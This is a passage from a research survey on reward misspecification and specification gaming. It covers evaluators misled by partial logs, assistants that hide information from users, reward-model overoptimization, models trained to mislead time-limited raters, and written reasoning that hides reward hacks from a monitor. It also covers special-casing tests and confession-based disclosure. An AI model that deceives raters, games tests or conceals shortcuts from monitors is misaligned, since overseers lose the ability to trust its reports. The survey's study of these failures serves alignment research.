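In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent has installed the programming language Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success is worth 5, failure is worth −1, and the two are equally likely. The default log records only failures, so a successful installation looks the same as no attempt. A verbose log proves success, but 1 is subtracted because reading it is a nuisance. The table compares an evaluator who puts the probability of success at 0.9 when the log shows no failure with one who puts it at 0.1.

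| Agent's choice | True value | Estimate by trusting evaluator | Estimate by sceptical evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install with default log | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Install with verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Skip the installation | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The trusting evaluator gives credit for work that the agent never did, so training favours skipping the work. The agent isn't penalised for effort in this example, but an attempt might visibly fail. With the sceptical evaluator, training favours the verbose log, which is overjustification. Training switches between the two at a probability of 0.3, and no level of trust leads to the best choice, which is to install NumPy with the default log.

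Skipping the installation is deceptive inflation, but it also meets the literal definition of overjustification, because it leaves no good work for the evaluator to underrate. Overjustification therefore covers more than sacrificing performance to look good.

An evaluator's suspicion can also lead an agent to attempt work it should leave alone. In the example with r = 1, suppose that installing the software is worth 10 but succeeds only 10% of the time. The agent should not try, because an honestly logged attempt is worth −3.5 on average. But an evaluator who is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure values that log at −5.4. Training therefore favours the attempt, even though it will probably fail, because logging it honestly shows that the agent is not hiding a failure.

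These problems would disappear if the evaluator knew the agent's policy and reasoned perfectly about it. An evaluator who knows that the agent suppresses errors would read a silent log as a failure, and the estimate in the first example would return to 0.2. Lang and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, J_obs equals J for every policy, but they consider the assumption unrealistic. The policy keeps changing during training, so a belief that was accurate for an early version may be wrong for a later one.

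### When the feedback reveals the true objective

The training procedure is partly at fault because it assumes the evaluator saw everything. A developer who knew exactly what the evaluator believes after seeing each log could instead treat each rating as an equation, in which the log's value equals the average value of the runs that might have produced it, weighted by how likely the evaluator thinks each run is.

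In the NumPy example, these equations are enough. The trusting evaluator values a silent log at 4.5, based on a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance that the agent skipped the work. We can calculate the value of skipping from other logs. The difference in value between doing nothing and an immediate visible failure is the penalty for failing. Adding that penalty back to the value of a run in which Python succeeded and NumPy failed gives the value of stopping after Python. If we count that value as 0, success must be worth 4.5/0.9 = 5.

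The example with suppressed errors remains ambiguous. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent turned off error messages, so the ratings show only an average of the values of the two cases. If the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely and values the log at 11, success could be worth 11 in both cases, or 1 with error messages on and 21 with them off. An agent trained on the second pair of values would suppress errors. More ratings of the same kind would not help, because both pairs would produce the same ratings.

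Lang and colleagues give a general condition. Let B be the matrix of the evaluator's beliefs, and let Γ be the matrix that adds up the rewards of individual states to give the return of a whole run. The feedback determines G up to a constant exactly when

ker B ∩ im Γ = {0}.

Here ker B contains every change to the values of runs that cancels out in all the evaluator's averages, and im Γ contains every change that altering the rewards of states could produce. The evaluator cannot detect a change that belongs to both.

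They tested the idea on four versions of these examples with a simulated evaluator. Ordinary training chose the wrong policy in all four, and training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs chose the right one in three. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that case was still ambiguous. In another of their examples, accounting for the evaluator's beliefs can produce worse behaviour than ordinary training does, because some objectives that fit the feedback perfectly lead to bad policies.

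If there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred objective. A larger practical obstacle is that the belief matrix B must have an entry for every pair of possible log and possible run, and nobody forms beliefs in that much detail. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaces whole runs with features, the general properties that an evaluator cares about. The developer then needs to know how strongly the evaluator believes each feature is present.

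In the invoice case, the features might be reading dates correctly and exporting them correctly. An evaluator who always assumes that the export works when the reading works will reveal only the combined value of the two. If the evaluator believes, after seeing some logs, that one works without the other, the developer can use the ratings to infer each value separately. These beliefs can be false, as long as the developer knows what they are. For example, an evaluator who wrongly thinks that a robot hand has grasped an object still reveals that grasping is good.

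Lang and Forré call a model of the evaluator complete if the feature beliefs produced by the available logs are varied enough to determine the value of every possible run. They also prove that the developer can use a richer set of features without knowing the evaluator's exact list. This works if the evaluator's features can be calculated from the richer set by a linear formula that fits the evaluator's beliefs, and if the resulting model is complete. They suggest using the internal representations of a large AI model as the richer set, but the proposal is preliminary and includes no experiments. A larger set of features is more likely to include what the evaluator has in mind, but the model then needs more varied logs to be complete.

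### Other beliefs that affect the ratings

An evaluator can see everything that happened and still misjudge what will happen next. *RLHS* (2025) argues that misalignment from human feedback arises more generally when people are very uncertain about the present state of the world or about the future. It proposes collecting feedback after showing evaluators simulated consequences. For instance, a rater might approve of a patch on the day it arrives but change their mind after seeing a simulated year of accounts.

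*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, 2025) reports a human study in which people's beliefs about the agent's abilities significantly affected their preferences, and simple interventions could change those beliefs. The paper also bounds the error in the final policy by the mismatch between the evaluator's beliefs and an ideal set of beliefs. In simulations, it was often a mistake for evaluators to assume that the agent would act optimally.

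The system that learns from the ratings may also have incomplete information. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers an agent that sees a user's words and clicks but not the user's goals or feelings. A reward model that uses only the current observation cannot distinguish two histories that end in the same words, even if the user's situation differs. The paper proposes basing the reward on probabilities inferred from the whole history, and it bounds the error when these probabilities are inexact.

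Li and colleagues instead try to show evaluators more of the agent's behaviour by training a second model to search the full record of each run for deception. In their experiments with small models, this reduced deception more than fixed monitors did. The method helps only with deception that leaves some trace in the record.

### An assistant that shares its user's goal

So far, the agent has gained from the evaluator's false impression because its score depends on that impression. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) removes this conflict of interest by having the human and the assistant share a reward. It extends the paperclips-and-staples game so that each may see things the other does not.

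An assistant that shares the user's goal often has reason to be open about its behaviour. In one example, an assistant installs a library on a machine where logging is off, with an even chance of success. The user then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the library works and −2 if it does not. Without a log, running the experiment would yield −0.5 on average, so the user does not run it and gets 0. If the assistant turns logging on, the user runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore reveals its errors, because here the user relies on the log to make a decision, not to score the assistant.

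Even so, such an assistant may have reason to limit what the user sees. Emmons and colleagues call an action observation-interfering if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the user a strictly more informative view. They find three incentives for taking such actions.

The assistant may know something that it cannot tell the user directly. Suppose a user lists the available versions of a program, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the other software on the machine. The assistant can remove the incompatible versions from the list so that any version the user chooses will work. In this example, every optimal pair of strategies for the user and the assistant requires some interference with what the user sees.

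Whether the filtered list contains less information depends on what the user knows about the filter. A user who knows the assistant's rule learns from the list which versions are compatible, which the full list would not show. Emmons and colleagues prove that when we judge the assistant's whole policy in this way, instead of each action separately, some optimal pair of strategies always avoids interference. An assistant that could tell the user which versions work would not need to filter the list either, but in practice messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

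The assistant may also want to learn what the user prefers. Suppose a user cares a great deal whether a computer is built for graphics processors or ordinary ones, and only slightly about the brand of chip. If both available machines use ordinary processors, the user's choice reveals only the minor preference. The assistant can learn the major one by falsely displaying one of the machines as a graphics machine. It could ask instead, but Emmons and colleagues consider assistants that make so many decisions that asking each time would be a burden. A user who believed the display would have a false belief about the machine they had chosen.

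Finally, because people make mistakes, less information can sometimes lead them to better choices. In one example, a user must pick one of two settings for a command. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting, so the user expects that setting to be worth 4. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose correctly more often when more is at stake. With β = 1, the user gets 3.93 on average with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. The summary does slightly better only because users are more careful when they expect a stake of 4 than when they know it is 1. The calculation does not include the manual's length, which is the more intuitive reason to prefer a summary.

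Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user choosing among five products. Each product's value was the sum of two qualities, one visible to the user and the other visible only to the assistant, and only for some products. The assistant could hide products but could not send messages. When the assistant had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average result. The more it knew, the more products it was worth hiding, until hiding more would have wasted too much of what the user knew. If the user chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide all but one product, which made the choice for the user.

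An agent's log could lack a warning because the agent was trained on its evaluator's impressions or because it is sparing its user a distraction. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they withhold information and let users override the decision. They call hiding information interference, not deception, because it makes a user who knows the assistant's policy less certain but does not make the user's beliefs systematically wrong.

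## Training experiments with faulty rewards and limited evaluators

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether training on a proxy or on a person's approval has made an agent do worse on the true objective, because there is rarely a record of that objective to compare with the score. Experimenters get around this by picking tasks where they can calculate the true objective, rewarding the agent for something else, and scoring its behaviour on both. They can also change only the reward, which lets them attribute a change in behaviour to it. But they usually pick the fault in the reward too, so their results are poor evidence of how often real rewards have such faults.

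### More capable agents and sudden losses

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: road traffic, pandemic policy, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. (Laidlaw and colleagues later reused the first three simulations.) Some rewards covered everything that mattered but weighted it wrongly. Others used a different concept from the intended one, such as high average speed instead of short commutes, or measured the right thing in only part of the simulation. Pan and colleagues then trained neural networks of different sizes on each reward. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

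| Simulation | Fault in the reward | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for changing lanes too small | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Yes, abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes, abruptly |
| Pandemic | Weight on health too small | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes, abruptly |
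| Riverraid | Weight on smooth movement too small | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Diabetes | Health risk replaces cost of treatment | Yes, gradually |

The abrupt falls happened when larger networks switched to a different strategy. When the reward was based on average speed instead of commute time, small networks learned to merge their cars onto the motorway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks learned to block the ramp, a strategy that Laidlaw and colleagues later studied. A developer who extrapolated only from tests of the small networks would have had no warning of this change.

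Training time and precision of control mattered as well as model size. In Riverraid, longer training on the reward that underweighted smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, even though larger networks did no harm there. In the traffic task, giving the agent finer control of its acceleration left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward.

The proxies were not obviously bad either. Across repeated runs of the same agent, the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated in nearly every case, including several where the true reward fell. The problem did not occur in the pairs with the highest correlations, which fits Laidlaw and colleagues' later bound.

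Some of the "true" rewards are open to dispute. In the diabetes simulation, the larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues counted this as a failure for a patient who wants the cheapest treatment, pricing insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at $1,350. Many patients would prefer the proxy. The result still shows that an agent can get better at one objective while getting worse at another. However, the count of five out of nine depends on which objectives the researchers called true and which faults they thought to try, so it is not an estimate of how many reward functions fail.

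Pan and colleagues also tried to catch the bad policies without using the true reward, by measuring how much each policy's actions differed from those of a smaller, trusted one. Every detector they reported scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

### The rise and fall of the true score

Language models behave in far more varied ways than a simulated car, and collecting enough human judgments to measure their true quality is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, instead of people, to compare pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and checked the results with the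 gold model.

They used two methods of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. Gao and colleagues measured how far each method had moved the model from its starting point by d, the square root of the KL divergence, and fitted these curves to the true score R:

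R = d(α − β·d) for best-of-n,

R = d(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning.

In each formula, α describes how fast the true score rises at first, and β describes how strongly it later curves downward. The constants differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = α/(2β). The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so if α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the true score peaks at 1 with about 150 candidates. It falls to 0.75 with 22,000 candidates and to zero with 24 million, which is no better than taking the first answer.

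Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Both of its constants changed smoothly with the size of the small reward model, so the researchers could also predict roughly how high the true score would peak. More training data helped too, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance.

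The fall matters for the theory because the true score would have kept rising if the errors were independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues also derive this result and note that it cannot explain what they saw. Either the errors have a different distribution or they depend on the answer.

Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation, presumably because it was better to begin with, but its true score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was almost the same. This seems to conflict with Pan and colleagues' results. One plausible reason is that Pan's small networks could not carry out the harmful strategy at all, whereas both of Gao's models could already write a wide range of answers before optimisation. Two sizes are also too few to establish a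 trend. Zhao and colleagues' programming tasks show a third pattern, with larger shortfalls in the smaller models. So it is not safe to assume that specification gaps simply grow or shrink with capability.

A penalty on KL divergence didn't help much either. In this setup it had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on the training settings.

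### What later studies of language models add

The same rise and fall occurs in methods that train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fits the results of these methods well, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the true score. But a quadratic in d fits about equally well, so the data support the general shape more than the exact formula. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

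The pattern also appeared when OpenAI deliberately trained models against a weak grader. *How confessions can keep language models honest* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the models' accuracy rose when measured by the weak grader but fell when measured by a stronger one.

The main revision concerns data. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the gain in true reward is at most

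σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula combines two limits. The limit in K arises because a policy that stays close to its starting point cannot put much more weight on good answers. The other arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant answer among them.

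The second limit grows very slowly. If p is 1 and K is large, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8 standard deviations and 300,000 allow 5.2, so 500 times as much data raises the limit by 37%. The formula also suggests optimising only as far as K grows in line with log(pM), which means that justifying each additional unit of KL divergence takes about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then used them to choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest reward model, √(log M) fit the peak true score with an R² of 0.992, log M with 0.990, and a straight line in M with only 0.571. The data clearly show steeply diminishing returns, but they distinguish between the two logarithmic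 rules only for the larger reward models.

The theorem explains the ceiling better than the fall in true reward. Aouad and colleagues show that the ceiling is nearly reachable using a construction in which the proxy is the best possible estimate of the true reward given the comparisons. Optimising such an estimate harder never lowers the expected true reward. Real reward models are worse estimates, and the fall must come from this difference. Aouad and colleagues also selected or reweighted answers from a fixed pool instead of training a policy, so their results extend Gao's best-of-n experiments more directly than the reinforcement-learning ones.

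In both sets of experiments, a large language model, the "gold" model, supplies the true reward, so the results measure the gap between a small model and a large one, but not between the large model and people. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that the second gap matters more as developers replace human raters with AI judges. The policy is then trained on one model's approximation of what people value, and it can learn to exploit whatever the judge misses. If the gold model shares a weakness with the small reward models, such as a bias toward confident prose, exploiting that weakness would register as an improvement in these experiments.

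### A cleaning robot small enough to check by hand

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a simulation in which every part of the specification gap is visible. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, with dirt in four and a bin in another. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or it can cover the dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty, including the covered ones. The true reward counts only the units delivered to the bin.

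The sensor's count starts at 20 and can reach 24. Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. One covered all the dirt, averaging 24.0 on the sensor and delivering nothing. The other, an honest policy, averaged 23.9 and delivered 3.6 units. The honest policy thus had no advantage on the sensor, and covering dirt takes far fewer steps.

Osei then trained a small network for 500 episodes of 40 steps each, rewarding it for increases in the sensor's count and for moving towards dirt or the bin. The trained robot reached a count of 23 and delivered nothing. There are two ways to cheat this sensor: to cover the dirt, or to pick it up and never take it to the bin. The robot covered two cells, and its final count implies that it picked up a third unit and kept it. (Osei's own tally lists only two units for this robot, which would give a count of 22.)

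The remedy deducts 2 from the training reward for each cell the robot covers and another 2 if it is still carrying dirt at the end. After 800 episodes, the new robot also reached a count of 23, but it covered nothing and delivered two of the four units. It was still carrying a third when time ran out, and it never picked up the fourth. Osei describes both exploits as eliminated. This is true of the covering, but the robot still ended up carrying dirt, which may just be because it navigated slowly.

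The penalty works because of a simple piece of bookkeeping. Any dirt that no longer shows on the sensor has been delivered, covered or carried off, so over a whole episode

gain in sensor count = units delivered + cost.

For the second robot, this is 3 = 2 + 1. Osei emphasises that the robot never receives the true reward during training, but anyone who can measure the cost can calculate that reward, because subtracting the cost once from the sensor's gain gives the number of units delivered. The remedy required a designer who already knew both ways of cheating and could observe each of them, which the sensor could not. The equivalent in the invoice case would be to correct the agent's neglect of the export by writing tests for it, which is good advice but helps only with gaps that somebody has already found.

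The penalty may not account for most of the improvement. The second robot also trained for longer, and half of each training batch came from recordings of an honest policy. In an earlier version, a software fault gradually overwrote these recordings, and the robot's deliveries fell back towards those of the unpenalised robot even though the penalty was still in place. Osei did not report results for a robot trained with the recordings but without the penalty, so the effects of the two cannot be separated. All the training used a single layout.

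### Raters with too little time

Human raters can notice things a sensor would miss, but only if they have time to look. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how training a model on rewards that resemble human approval affects raters' judgment. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short Python program.

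For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on the general preferences of users of a public chatbot website. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model for programming, so they watched how people check programs. People typically wrote two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. This reward agreed with individual raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63).

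They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, without saying which was which. The readers had three minutes per question and the students had ten. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
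|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase in that column. Approval rose because the raters overestimated more of the wrong answers, which matches what Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

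In the first row, each question had only two possible answers, so random guessing would be wrong half the time. Raters did worse than that after the model was trained, and they were not doing well before. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or well over 3,000 words, and few people can read that much in three minutes. The raters therefore had to rely heavily on the model's arguments, which became more convincing with training. The trained model invented better evidence and contradicted itself less often when defending a wrong answer.

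In programming, the trained model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. The student raters turned to testing, but the model's incorrect programs could pass every test they wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full test suite, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. The raters found an error in the original model's program with their first test but accepted the trained model's program.

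Wen and colleagues found that the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness does not explain their errors. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, so the result did not depend on a few gullible people. The best evidence that the faulty reward caused the damage, rather than reinforcement learning itself, comes from a further model that they trained on true correctness. Its answers became more accurate, and when it was wrong it misled raters far less often.

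The study does not show how much of the damage came from the time limit, because no raters judged the same answers without one. The problem occurred even with the first reading reward, which was trained on judgments people made without a time limit. The models were also small by current standards, at 7 billion parameters.

One response is to search the model's internal activity for signs that it is misleading someone. Wen and colleagues adapted a probe that had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. On their own model, the probe did no better than guessing. A detector tested only on misbehaviour that researchers planted may therefore fail on misbehaviour that ordinary training produces.

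### A grader that could see the written reasoning

Developers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A plan to special-case a test often appears there, and a monitor can flag it. But the reasoning is useful evidence only while the model has no incentive to change what it writes.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, gives figures on what happens when that condition fails (main passage quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). To estimate how training affects the written reasoning, Google analysed an existing small run that was not part of any production model. The grader in that run could see the reasoning, so what the model wrote there could affect its reward. Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from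 11.2% to 36.4%.

Features of the model's solutions that Google associates with reward hacking became 26% more common. If the number of hacks rose by the same proportion, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell from 89 to 80. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have recorded a modest improvement while the problem was getting worse. Baker describes the same mechanism in explaining why schools often don't pay teachers by test scores.

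A model might also stop mentioning a shortcut because the shortcut has become routine and no longer needs planning. This explanation is less likely here because, in a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, although one small run of each kind cannot show how large the effect would be in other models.

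### A separate reward for admitting shortcuts

If a model reveals less when disclosures can reduce its reward, a developer could try rewarding disclosure instead. OpenAI tested this in 2025 with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After answering, the model receives a request for a "confession", in which it lists every instruction the answer should have satisfied, assesses whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any doubts. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the answer.

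In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model could not easily count its words, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. These labels might have fooled a careless grader. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

The two rewards must be kept separate. Boaz Barak and three colleagues at OpenAI, quoted in Willison (2026), compare the confession to an "anonymous tip line" on which a culprit can collect a reward for turning itself in and still keep the proceeds of the crime. They hypothesize that this arrangement will teach models to be as honest as possible.

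The weak grader described earlier was a demanding test of the confessions, because OpenAI graded them as weakly as the answers. As the model learned to exploit the grader, its answers got worse but its confessions improved, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its failures. OpenAI's explanation is that an accurate account, with evidence, is easier to produce than a coherent false one. This is plausible for a model that has just faked a word count, but less certain for one that can write false accounts as convincing as the arguments in Wen and colleagues' study. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, with limited computation and data.

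Averaged over OpenAI's tests, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it concealed or missed depends on how often it broke its instructions. That share would be about 7% if it broke them in 60% of cases, and 22% if it broke them in 20%.

Confessions do not stop a model from taking shortcuts, and they depend on the model knowing that it has fallen short. OpenAI found that nearly all the missed violations came from ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model had not noticed. In the invoice case, an agent that knew it had never opened the export module could report this, and the firm would know where to look, but if the agent believed the date code was the whole job, it would honestly report that it had finished.

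The 4.4% also comes from tests that OpenAI designed to provoke misbehaviour. Violations may be much rarer in ordinary work, and those that do occur may be harder for the model to recognise, so a customer cannot use the figure to estimate how many finished jobs contain an unreported shortcut.

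## Experiments in which the reward is correct and the agent still falls short

In most of the training experiments above, researchers gave the agent a faulty reward or a rater with too little time, and its behaviour suffered. An agent can also do the wrong thing when its reward is correct, and a classroom exercise on a grid of 25 squares shows why.

### Two reasons for walking into a pit

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool in which an agent learns to cross a small grid. The agent earns 10 for reaching the far corner and loses 0.1 for any other step. Two squares are pits, which end the attempt and normally carry a penalty of 10. The agent uses Q-learning, a method that estimates how much reward each move from each square will eventually bring and updates the estimate after every move. Rewards lose 5% of their value for each step of delay.

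Students can edit these rewards, and in one exercise they pay the agent for falling into a pit. With a pit reward of 5, the agent learned to walk into a pit in all ten of Jueng's training runs. With a pit reward of 20, it did the same. Both cases look like reward hacking, so Jueng computed the best possible policy under each edited reward. The goal is eight steps away and the nearest pit is four, which makes the two routes worth

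goal: 0.95⁷ · 10 − 0.1 · (1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.38,

pit: 0.95³ · R − 0.1 · (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.857R − 0.285,

where R is the pit reward. The two are equal when R is 7.774.

When R is 20, the pit route is worth 16.86, so the agent has correctly optimised a bad reward. When R is 5, the pit route is worth only about 4.0, and the agent gives up more than a third of the reward it could have earned. The goal still earns more under the written reward, but the agent never learned the goal's value because a pit is closer and every training attempt ended in one. Jueng admits to first misreading this case as reward hacking. A new reward would fix the behaviour when R is 20, but when R is 5 the agent needs to explore more.

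Nobody can compute the best policy for a coding agent, but part of the method still applies. Finding one policy that scores higher on the same reward is enough to show that the agent has not fully optimised it. If the firm's tests did cover the export, and a programmer's repair scored higher on them than the agent's, the tests could not fully explain the crash. Failing to find a better-scoring repair would be much weaker evidence that the agent had fully optimised the reward.

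### Approved answers with the wrong reasoning

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, trained a model only on answers they approved of, and it still became more likely to game tests. They used this procedure:

1. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini coding problems together with test cases, one of which was wrong. An added instruction told the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for them, and 28% of its answers did so.
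2. They sampled ten answers to each problem and kept only answers without special cases, using a language-model judge and then checking many by hand. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained the model to reproduce these answers, but removed the added instruction from the prompt.

On new problems from the same source, the trained model wrote special cases significantly more often than the original model. When the researchers left the instruction in place during training, the rate fell.

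Each training example contained a program and the reasoning that preceded it, and Azarbal and colleagues blame the reasoning. The model mentions a test case in half of the reasoning traces, states an intention to pass the tests in 32%, and notes that a test is wrong in 20%. In one example, a function should return the largest of three numbers, but a test expects 10 when one of the numbers is 30. The model plans to return the first number in certain cases to satisfy the test, then writes a correct program anyway. Training on this example reinforces the plan as well as the correct program.

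Several readers of the post thought the result was less surprising because the labels were perfect only for the final program. One guessed that the effect would mostly vanish if the model trained on programs alone. Azarbal agreed that training without the reasoning would be a valuable test, but replied that most of the traces look innocent. Of ten sampled at random, two were clearly suspicious and one was borderline. The researchers also think the reasoning matters, but they were surprised that it could outweigh final answers that were honest every time. They conclude that developers may need to reinforce the right reasons as well as the right outcomes.

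Alternatively, the model may have picked up hidden quirks of its own earlier output, and the content of the reasoning may hardly have mattered. To check, the researchers trained other OpenAI models on the same examples. GPT-4o then wrote more special cases, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had started at high rates, wrote fewer. But every model wrote more of them than it did after training with the instruction left in, so hidden quirks can't be the full explanation.

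"Perfect" also needs qualification, because the judge checked for special cases, not for mistakes. One of the ten published samples should count the swaps needed to sort a list of zeros and ones, but it counts the wrong pairs and returns 1 for the list 0, 1, which is already sorted. A mistake like this probably doesn't teach a model to game tests. Still, the labels showed whether an answer was honest, not whether it was correct, and the model learned by imitating selected answers instead of through reinforcement learning.

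The researchers say this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier models hack rewards today. But because it exists, a developer who finds an agent gaming its tests cannot safely infer that training rewarded the agent for doing so.

### Reversing the prompts

If moving answers from a permissive prompt to a neutral one increases gaming, moving them the other way might reduce it. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* (Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues, 2025) tests this. In one experiment, the reward is the number of visible tests passed, and one of the tests is wrong. The model writes its answers under an instruction never to hard-code test cases. The training step then replaces that instruction with one to do anything to pass, and leaves the scores unchanged.

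Under the permissive prompt, an honest answer is an example of behaving well even when the instructions allow otherwise. If a dishonest answer scores highly, the model learns to associate dishonesty with having permission. The method reduced special-casing in this experiment, and sycophancy and the overwriting of evaluation functions in others. The two prompts had to differ. In an experiment on chat answers with easily gamed criteria, using the same prompt to write the answers and to train on them increased gaming, even when that prompt discouraged it. A general invitation to overfit the criteria worked better than a description of the particular exploit, so a developer may not need to predict the exact failure.

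Recontextualisation makes the model somewhat worse at following instructions, because it trains the model on answers that don't quite do what the prompt asks. In the sycophancy experiment, the model followed 60.1% of a set of precise, checkable instructions before this stage of training, 57.6% after ordinary training, and about 55.5% after recontextualised training. The method may also do some harm when the reward is already good. In an experiment where a lie detector caught 95% of lies, the final deception rate was 4.4% with ordinary training and 6.0% with recontextualisation, though a difference that small could be noise.

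Recontextualisation seemed to prevent deception with a weaker detector, but the researchers later found that random prompts did about as well. Changing the prompt had caused the training algorithm to ignore many answers, which kept the model closer to its starting point.

Inoculation prompting, a closely related method, has had mixed results. It also asks for the bad behaviour during training, but does not discourage it when the model writes its answers. According to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), Anthropic used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but it gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) measured hacking rates of 23% to 45% after inoculation, depending on the prompt used for testing, with large variation between runs. Without a countermeasure, the rate was 49.8% under the prompt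 used in training.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent may learn a goal that earns full reward in training and keep pursuing it in places where it earns nothing. This is called goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from goal misspecification, in which the goal people give the system is itself an imperfect proxy.

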